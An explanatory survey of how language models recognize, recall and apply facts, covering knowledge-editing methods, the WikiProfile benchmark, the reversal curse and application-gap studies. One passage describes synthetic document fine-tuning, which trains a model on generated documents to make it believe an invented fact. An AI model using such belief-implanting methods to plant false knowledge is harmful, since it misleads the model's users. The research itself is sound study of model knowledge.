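# Recognition and Application of Facts in Language Models, Compared with the Results of Knowledge Editing

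## What it means for a model to recognize, recall and apply a fact

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It picks up many facts about the world while learning to predict, but it is hard to tell whether it has learned a particular fact. A model may recognize the right answer in a list but fail to recall it without the list. It may also recall the answer on request but then write a travel plan that ignores it. Knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch, has a similar problem. An edited model gives the new fact when asked for it directly, but often doesn't apply it to questions that depend on it.

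### How a language model predicts text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that stands for a token at a particular layer is a hidden state, or internal state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next in this way:

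h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. Each layer adds two terms, a and m, to the hidden state it receives. Attention produces a, which brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time, produces m. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

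Hidden states last only while the model is processing a given text, but the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, remain afterward. Training sets the weights, so they must somehow store each native fact, meaning one the model learned in its original training. Nothing in the weights looks like a list of facts. At the lowest level, holding the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle means putting a high probability on "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", as a GPT model does.

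Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris), so that they can study many such cases at once. The subject and relation form a question, and the object is the answer to score. Replacing the object gives a false candidate for a test or the target of an edit. When the object of one triple is the subject of another, the two can be combined into a question that requires both facts. The format also fits Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that MLPs in the model's middle layers take in a subject and output its properties. It fits ordinary prose less well. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which takes its facts from Wikipedia, treats each one as a proposition linking two entities because the relation in a real sentence is often too complex for a single label.

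### Recognition, recall, application and encoding

Recognition is choosing or confirming the correct fact when the model is shown it, as in "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris or in Rome?" or "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?" Recall is producing the fact in answer to a direct question that offers no candidates, such as "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" Application is using the fact in a question or task that depends on it but does not state it. For example, a model asked to plan a weekend around a visit to the tower has to choose flights and a hotel for the right city. Application can also be tested with a multi-hop question, whose answer combines two or more facts. Answering "What currency does a visitor need at the Eiffel Tower?" combines the facts that the tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, and France uses the euro. A wrong answer does not show which step failed, so the question tests whether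 the model can apply the tower's location only if the model also has the other facts.

Choosing an answer and confirming one are slightly different tests. A model can choose correctly just by rating Paris above Rome, but to confirm correctly it has to rate Paris above some threshold and Rome below it. A model that says yes to everything will place the tower in both cities, so testers include false candidates. The test is harder when those candidates are plausible. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London". Scores also depend on how often guessing succeeds. A coin flip gets half of all two-way choices right, while a random city is almost never the right answer to an open question, so a score of 80% on two-way choices is not obviously better than 60% on open questions.

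The two scores should also come from the same facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), which uses nearly the same definitions of recognition and recall, illustrates the problem. After further training on a specialized domain, a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests contain different questions in different formats, so this pattern does not show on its own that the model lost recall but kept recognition. *Knowing but Not Saying* treats the pattern as a reason to investigate further.

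A fact is encoded if it is present in the model's weights. Researchers can't read it directly from the weights, so they infer it from behavior. In the WikiProfile benchmark, Calderon and colleagues give a model a passage from the source article, cut off just before the answer, and check whether it completes the passage correctly. For the Eiffel Tower, that might be an encyclopedia paragraph about the 1889 World's Fair that stops at "stands on the Champ de Mars in". This is easier than recall because the surrounding text resembles what the model saw in training. The test can miss a fact that is encoded, and a model can also guess the answer from context. To limit the guessing, Calderon and colleagues measure encoding with thinking switched off, so the model answers without first generating text to work through the question.

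The terms recall and recognition come from the study of human memory, where psychologists have long distinguished remembering a name from picking it out of a list. Some of their theories, known as dual-process models, hold that the two abilities rely on related but partly separate mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for language models. To give a yes-or-no verdict, a model selects from very few tokens, but to produce an answer it selects each token from the whole vocabulary and can go wrong at each step. This explanation is plausible for long names but less so for an answer as short as "Paris".

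*Before the Word* (2026) looked in small models for something similar to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. It warns against taking the analogy too far, because a language model has no separate stage for the forms of words and the experiments did not measure a feeling of knowing, which is central to the human state. The similarity lies in the pattern of right and wrong answers. Recognition and recall are therefore best read here as names for what a test requires, not for processes inside the model.

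### Moving the tower to Rome

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2024) divides editing into inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge. A standard example of modification replaces (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris) with (Eiffel Tower, location, Rome). The edited model should recognize the new fact by choosing Rome over Paris, recall it by answering "Rome" when asked for the city, and apply it by sending a weekend visitor to Italy. Asking which currency the visitor needs can't test this edit, because France and Italy both use the euro and the model would pass even if the edit had failed completely. A question can test an edit only if the old and new facts lead to different answers, as they do for a question about the language on street signs near the tower.

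After Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote that the tower stands across from St Peter's Basilica. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried the same edit, mostly on the small model GPT-2, and found that its effect was narrower than this example suggests. The model wrote about a tower in Rome as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower", but it still placed the tower in Paris when prompted about Paris instead. Researchers have since built systematic tests of ripple effects, the changes in related facts that should follow from an edit.

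Before scoring whether a model applies an edited fact, an evaluator has to decide what should follow from the edit. The survey's formal definition says that an edited model must answer differently on the edited fact and exactly as before on everything else. Taken literally, that would forbid the tower's country from changing along with its city, which nobody wants. The survey discusses ripple effects elsewhere, but the definition does not say where the change should stop, for example whether the Champ de Mars, the park at the foot of the tower, should move too. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair, asking an edited model for an article on each place. The two articles should agree with each other while changing as few other true facts as possible. That rule is reasonable, but someone had to choose it, whereas the world settles what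 follows from a native fact. This makes a failure to apply an edited fact harder to score.

Editing methods fall into four main families. Locate-then-edit methods find the weights that seem to hold a fact and change only those. The best known is Meng and colleagues' ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a single MLP weight matrix W as a lookup table. It computes a key k that stands for the subject, searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome", and then replaces the matrix with

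W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and Λ is the vector that makes the key k return v. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that disturbs the other entries least. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, which allows thousands of edits, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that leave a chosen set of other facts alone. The "locate" half of the name deserves some caution. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of notes from the laboratory of Bau himself, describe later work by Hase and colleagues in which the layer where tracing finds a fact was no guide to the best layer to edit.

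Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model further on statements of the new fact, often with paraphrases, and the training process determines which weights change. It is simple, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it tends to overfit and to damage the model's other knowledge.

Synthetic document fine-tuning also continues training, on many generated documents written as if the fact were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds. The description spells out background and consequences, so it can also cover whether the Champ de Mars moves. A language model then writes varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Training uses 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag that marks the synthetic documents,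 the trained model brings up the new fact in unrelated answers.

Methods in the last family leave the weights unchanged and state the fact in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The edit lasts only while the fact is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues place these methods in a "recognition phase", by analogy with how people first meet new information. This use of the term is unrelated to recognition as defined above. Their survey also covers less common designs, such as a second network that learns to compute the weight change.

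### The names for the gap

Researchers have no agreed name for the gap between having a fact and using it. Davidson and colleagues study what they and many others call the generation-verification gap. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts that were new to the models and described a knowing-using gap. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models revised clinical guidelines and described a recognition-incorporation gap. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the term Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. For edited facts, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses the term reasoning gap.

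| Name | What the model does better | What it does worse | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation-verification gap (Davidson and colleagues) | Judge a proposed answer (recognition) | Produce the answer (recall) | In the weights |
| Knowing-using gap (Dai and colleagues) | Answer a direct question about a newly trained fact (recall) | Answer a multi-hop question that needs it (application) | In the weights, after fine-tuning |
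| Reasoning gap (*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*) | Answer a direct question about an edited fact (recall) | Carry it through several steps (application) | In the weights, after an edit |
| Recognition-incorporation gap (Zeng and colleagues) | Reflect in its response that guidance has changed | Work the whole change into a recommendation | In the prompt |
| Potemkin understanding (Mancoridis and colleagues) | Define a concept | Classify, produce or edit examples of it | In the weights |

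These terms can be misleading in places. In the medical study, "recognition" means that an evaluator judges the model's free-text recommendation to reflect the revised guideline, not that the model picks the right answer from a list. The model is given the new guideline and doesn't have to recall it, so the closest comparison in knowledge editing is a fact stated in a prompt. Potemkin understanding is a less close comparison because Mancoridis and colleagues define a concept as a set of rules, such as those for a haiku, and explicitly exclude single facts such as Abraham Lincoln's birth year. They also count a yes-or-no judgment about an example as *use* of the concept, while Davidson and colleagues treat a yes-or-no judgment as the easy half of the comparison.

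Gaps with the same name can measure different things. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) also measures a "Knowing–Using Gap", but between answering direct questions about a fictional character's memories and drawing on those memories in dialogue. The best of its memory systems left a gap of 20.1 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the medical study, recognized 98.0% of revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%. Zeng and colleagues also report this gap as 20.1 points, but the match is a coincidence. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) measures a "recognition-manipulation gap", between describing a new Chinese coinage and restoring the expression it came from. Knowing the size of one of these gaps helps little in predicting the size of another.

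### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

The generation-verification gap covers more than facts, and Davidson and colleagues divide it by what the model is verifying. In a factual gap, as in the tower example, a model confirms "Paris" but cannot supply it. In a computational gap, a solution is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. They connect this gap with P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but cannot write as well.

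Of factual knowledge, reasoning skill and taste, only factual knowledge can be traced to particular training text, because a fact can be stated in a sentence. A researcher can write the sentences, decide how often the model sees them, and score its answers as right or wrong. Davidson and colleagues did this with 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, then asked questions in formats absent from the training. Because the facts were invented, a model that answered correctly had almost certainly learned them from the paraphrases. Tests after every pass through the data showed that the models could recognize the facts before they could recall them. The same experiment isn't possible for a reasoning skill such as solving sudoku, which seems to draw on a large and scattered set of examples. Taste presumably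 draws on an even more scattered set, and it can't be scored objectively.

For real facts, the tracing is possible in principle but difficult in practice. The tower's location appears on so many web pages that estimating a model's exposure to it is nearly impossible, even with the full training data. For commercial models, whose training data is secret, Davidson and colleagues used the amount people write about a subject as a rough substitute for exposure. People write a lot about the closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, less about basketball scores, and very little about old lottery numbers.

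## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot recall

When a model gets a fact wrong, the first question is whether the fact is in its weights. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but a missing fact calls for a larger model or more training data, while a model that holds the fact but can't recall it may only need a different question or more reasoning before it answers. Calderon and colleagues call the two cases empty shelves and lost keys, and they built the WikiProfile benchmark to tell them apart.

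### The WikiProfile procedure

Calderon and colleagues started from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out names, dates and other items that the preceding text narrows to one correct answer without revealing it. The same model wrote questions about each item and checked them with Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had several good answers. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each.

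An invented fact shows what the questions are like. Suppose that a Wikipedia page names Edda Marsh as the designer of the Velmar Lighthouse.

- Two questions test encoding. One is the passage completion described earlier, here cut off after the words "to a design by". The other gives the same passage followed by a question about who designed the lighthouse, because chat models don't always continue a text as written.
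- Four questions test recall, with no passage. Two are direct questions, which ask who designed the lighthouse. Two are reverse questions, which ask which lighthouse Marsh designed. One question of each pair stays close to the page's wording and the other uses everyday language.
- Four questions test recognition. They repeat the recall questions with four options, of which three are false but plausible.

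The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers don't count. The model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5.

A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions with thinking off. It recalls the fact only if it passes all four recall questions, which it answers once with thinking off and once with it on. The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

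| Profile | Encoded? | Recalled without thinking? | Recalled with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Here are some invented scores for the lighthouse.

| Question | Correct out of 8, without thinking | Correct out of 8, with thinking |
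|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 7 | Not tested |
| Passage, then question | 8 | Not tested |
| Direct, page's wording | 7 | 8 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 | 8 |
| Reverse, page's wording | 3 | 7 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 1 | 6 |

The model encodes this fact but doesn't recall it without thinking, because it fails both reverse questions, even though it named Marsh in 13 of 16 answers to the direct ones. With thinking it passes all four questions, so its profile is recall with thinking. If thinking had raised the last score only to 4, the grade would have been exactly 0.5 and the profile would have been recall failure. The multiple-choice scores don't affect the profile, so a tester who needs only the profile can leave those questions out and save much of the roughly $500 that a full run on a leading model costs.

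### Results for 13 models

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile, leaving out the few facts whose answers the grader could not score.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
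| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
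| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, the fact is usually in the model's weights. GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98%. GPT-5 encodes but fails to directly recall 34% of the facts, and this share falls to 12% with thinking. For Gemini 3 Pro, it falls from 26% to 11%.

The size of the recall problem depends on how encoding and recall are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly, including the reverse ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when only direct questions are counted, and about 65% when all four are. Someone who only asks direct questions, such as who designed the lighthouse, should therefore expect about half as many failures as in the four-question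 results. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical comparisons between the page's phrasing and everyday phrasing.

They also conclude that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger models had also encoded many more facts. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 91% to 41%, so recall improved with size too.

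The difference between encoding and recall is clearest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, a gap of 21 points. The encoding gap was much wider in small models such as Gemma 3 4B. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore more likely to come from a missing fact in a small model and from failed recall in a strong one.

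### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they did not encode. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

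Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts. Or it might lead the model to write related material, such as a band's early history, that makes the stored fact easier to recall.

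More varied answers would make a model correct occasionally, but not reliably. The models trained to think answered correctly more consistently, which rules out luck as the main cause. It is harder to rule out that they worked the answers out. Calderon and colleagues prefer the third explanation because each question depends on a single fact and the gains fall mostly on encoded facts. That is reasonable, but the comparison group is small, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts.

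The benefit may also depend on training. Gemma 3 has no special training in thinking, so Calderon and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. Its larger versions then gave at least one correct answer to more questions, but were correct less consistently.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A". They invented celebrities and gave each one a description, such as the director of a made-up film. Every training sentence put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. Each set had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact.

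GPT-3 supplied the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions after training on sentences with the description first, but for none of them after training on sentences with the name first. In the second case, it also gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. The failure is specific to facts learned in training, because models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt.

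The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data.

Later work tied the effect to how models train. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task, while Llama, which only predicts the next token, scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

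WikiProfile adds a multiple-choice test of recognition. With thinking turned off, 12 of the 13 models had lower recall on reverse questions than on direct ones (74% against 82.9% for GPT-5). In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

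The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. Suppose a model has learned to recall Edda Marsh from the Velmar Lighthouse, but not the reverse. It cannot answer when asked which lighthouse Marsh designed. But if the Velmar Lighthouse is among the options, the model can recall Marsh from it. It would then recognize the answer without any link from Marsh to the lighthouse.

This would also explain why Berglund and colleagues found no trace of the reversed fact, because they measured the probability of the name without showing it to the model. Another difference is that their facts appeared in only one order, while a fact from Wikipedia may appear in both orders somewhere in the training data. The dispute matters little for this diagnosis because the fact is in the weights under either interpretation.

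### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

WikiProfile measures finished models, whereas Davidson and colleagues tracked how recognition and recall developed while their eight open models learned the invented facts. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3), with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They asked each yes-or-no question in two ways, whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to answer yes would not raise the score.

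Because recognition came first, models could for a time recognize facts well above chance but recall almost none of them. With more training the gap usually closed, and it closed faster in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch, did not reveal the gap because it could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

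Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts dropped sharply, while recognition fell more gradually and leveled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. A developer who tests only recall after further training could easily conclude that a model has lost facts it can still recognize.

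Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from the Gemini 3 and GPT 5.4 families on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognize many of the older and less discussed facts. They could recognize but not recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage. They never reached that last stage for lottery numbers. Strong models therefore lack many facts, and the 95 to 98% encoding rate applies only to Wikipedia facts like those in WikiProfile.

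Averaged over the three topics, GPT 5.4 recalled 45% of the facts and judged 73% of the candidates correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled 65% and judged 83% correctly. Guessing could produce gaps this large between each model's two scores. A model that recognized only the facts it could recall, and guessed yes or no on the rest, would get 45 + 55/2 = 72.5% with GPT 5.4's recall and 65 + 35/2 = 82.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

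The gap is more convincing for particular facts. GPT 5.4 recalled half the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for an average of 84%. It would have averaged 75% by guessing on the games whose scores it couldn't recall.

Davidson and colleagues found that raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve recall, which stayed at 45%. The model accepted more true statements (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61% instead of 64%). This doesn't necessarily contradict the gains in WikiProfile, because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, not one level of effort with another. The two studies also tested different kinds of facts. A model can write about a band's history until it recalls the bassist's name, but there is not much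 to write about a closing price.

### Recall after specialist training

Training a model for a specialist job can also lower its recall of general facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, from August 2026, Llama 3.1 8B's score on TriviaQA fell 21 points after the model was trained on medical exam questions. The researchers then tested the same facts with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The open-ended score fell from 63.1 to 43.8, but the multiple-choice score barely changed. The first token of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking.

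So the facts were mostly still there, and much of the drop came from the format and length of the model's answers rather than from failed recall. Of 300 questions that the model answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly afterward, 77.3% were marked wrong because the answer was in the wrong format or had too many words for a scoring rule that requires an exact match. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. The medical training data included an explanation with each answer, which probably taught the model to write at length. A tester should read some of the wrong answers before deciding that a model has lost access to a fact.

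Recognition can also decline. After the same medical training, Qwen2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, fell from 64.8 to 49.0.

### What a correct choice proves

In a four-way choice, a model that recognizes a share k of the facts and guesses on the rest will score

s = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 70% therefore means that the model recognizes about 60% of the facts. If it can always rule out two of the options and guesses between the other two, the same score means that it recognizes only 40%. Asking each question eight times, as in WikiProfile, exposes a model that picks at random, but not one that makes the same guess every time.

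Whether a model can rule out options depends on how the tester chose them. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes multiple-choice tests in which the false options came from other questions in the same benchmark. For a question about a European country, none of the false options was a place. The researchers suspected that models would reject such options without knowing the answer, so they had a language model write plausible ones.

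WikiProfile's false options are plausible in this sense, but a model can still rule some of them out using other facts. One question asks for the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr were two of the three former members, so a model that has learned who was in Friends Again can eliminate them and choose between the other two names, even if it has never learned anything about Paterson, the correct answer.

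Partial knowledge is enough even more often when the question is yes-or-no. A model that can recall only which team won a basketball game can reject a false score that gives the win to the other team, but it must recall every digit to give the score. Models also differ in how often they refuse to answer. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Nano refused many of the recall questions, while no model refused a recognition question. They also found that after a fact changed in training, their models often confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

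Recognition is therefore good evidence that the weights contain something about the fact, as long as the model reliably rejects false options that are close to the truth. It is weaker evidence that they contain the whole fact.

### Memorized wording and smaller cues

The encoding test has a different weakness. A model that finishes a sentence from Wikipedia may have memorized only the wording. Calderon and colleagues accept this and deliberately count memorization as proof that a fact is stored, not that the model can use it. The passage, which averages 116 words, also contains clues that the bare question lacks. Giving the model the same clues in new wording would help to distinguish memorized text from a stored fact, but WikiProfile does not include this test.

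The results with thinking partly address the doubt that a model may have memorized only the wording of a fact. A model that can answer all four questions about a fact with thinking has stored more than its wording. The strongest models do this for about half of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. Memorized wording remains a possible explanation for the rest, which make up 11 to 12% of facts and which the models fail on even with thinking.

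Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English questions, excluding single-token answers. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from the correct token rather than from being given any first token.

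The correct token still reveals part of the answer, which could help a model guess the rest. Sok and colleagues therefore don't count a corrected error as proof that the model encodes the fact, and they ran two further checks. Most of the corrected errors were on questions that the models could also answer without the cue when they reasoned through them in repeated attempts. The models also continued a correct first token more confidently than a false one that fit the question equally well and was equally probable beforehand. Both results suggest that many of the facts were in the weights.

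The method is useful only for diagnosis, because the tester has to know the answer already. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the correct answer, they gained little, because the models ranked their own wrong starts above the correct ones.

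## Testing whether a model applies what it knows

A model can get a task wrong because it doesn't know a fact or because it fails to apply it. To measure application alone, a tester has to check first that the model knows the fact or put the fact in the prompt. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly with concepts and professional rules rather than single facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower.

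### The conditional failure rate

Suppose a tester asks a model which city each of 100 landmarks is in, and then asks it to plan a trip to each one. The conditional failure rate counts only the landmarks that the model placed correctly:

F = W / N

N is the number of application answers that depend on a fact for which the model passed the check, and W is the number of those answers that are wrong. If the model names the correct city for 80 landmarks but sends the visitor to the wrong city for 24 of them, F is 24/80, or 0.30. Trips to the other 20 landmarks don't count, because the model may lack those facts.

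The rate is reliable only if the check accurately identifies which facts the model knows. A model that knows 60 of the 100 locations and guesses on the rest would pass about 80 yes-or-no checks. A quarter of the facts in N would then be facts it doesn't know, and its failures on them would look like failures of application. Recall is therefore a better check than recognition.

Luck also matters in the application task. To put yes-or-no and open-ended tasks on one scale, the tester divides by the error rate of a guesser:

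F′ = F / (1 − c)

Here c is the accuracy that guessing would produce. On a balanced yes-or-no task c is 0.5, so the correction doubles the error rate. A model with 72.5% accuracy has an error rate of 0.275, which becomes 0.55. On this scale 0 is a perfect score and 1 is no better than chance. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 0.55 means that it guesses on 55% of the questions and gets about half of those wrong.

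### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues applied this measure to 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They first asked each of seven models to define a concept. If the definition was correct, they scored the model on three uses of the concept:

- classifying examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme
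- generating an example that meets extra conditions
- editing an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses definitions as a check of understanding because people who can define a concept, such as a haiku, can usually also recognize and write examples of it. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text valid or invalid, with f\* as the correct interpretation. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. Exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular enough for such sets to exist. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on S but differs from it somewhere else.

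The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their failure rates at applying the concepts they had defined correctly. Only the classification rates are corrected for chance.

| Task | All seven models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
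| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to produce rhyming words for a poem that needed them. The models also sometimes rejected their own examples of a concept. All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed, so the rates shouldn't be used to predict what a current model will do.

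A more basic problem is that using a concept may be harder than defining it, or may take a second skill that the definition doesn't test. One game theory task required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). Some versions also required every number in the table to be different. A student who understands Pareto optimality could still get this wrong. In the literary tasks, a model might have to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".

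The results by subject suggest that these extra demands mattered. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was about 0.71 in game theory but only 0.16 for psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory item but only 18% of the items on biases. Having to search for numbers that satisfy several conditions at once might explain the difference. A general inability to use defined concepts can't explain it, because Gemini had defined the concepts correctly in both subjects.

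Classification shows the opposite pattern, with a corrected rate of about 0.69 for biases and 0.42 for game theory. The answer key may account for some of the failures on biases. The items were Reddit posts from people asking whether they were overreacting, and the correct label was the majority vote of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the same answer as the psychologist who was outvoted.

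Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. They support this with selected examples that are individually persuasive, but not with scores from people who took the same tests. When they required several correct classifications as well as the definition, performance on further classification questions improved only modestly. This is a good answer to the complaint that reciting a definition proves too little, but it doesn't help with the generation tasks, where the extra conditions are the main worry.

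### A check and a task with different instructions

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, reported a much larger gap in clinical reasoning. The models they tested scored 0.918 on checks of the relevant knowledge but 0.25 on the tasks that needed it. The tasks tested natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

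In one item, the premise describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The answer key marks this as a contradiction, because metformin is unsafe with such poor kidney function. In the knowledge check, the model judges whether this dose is contraindicated because severe kidney impairment raises the risk of lactic acidosis. Each check also has a matching false version. The six models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually passed the knowledge checks but failed the task.

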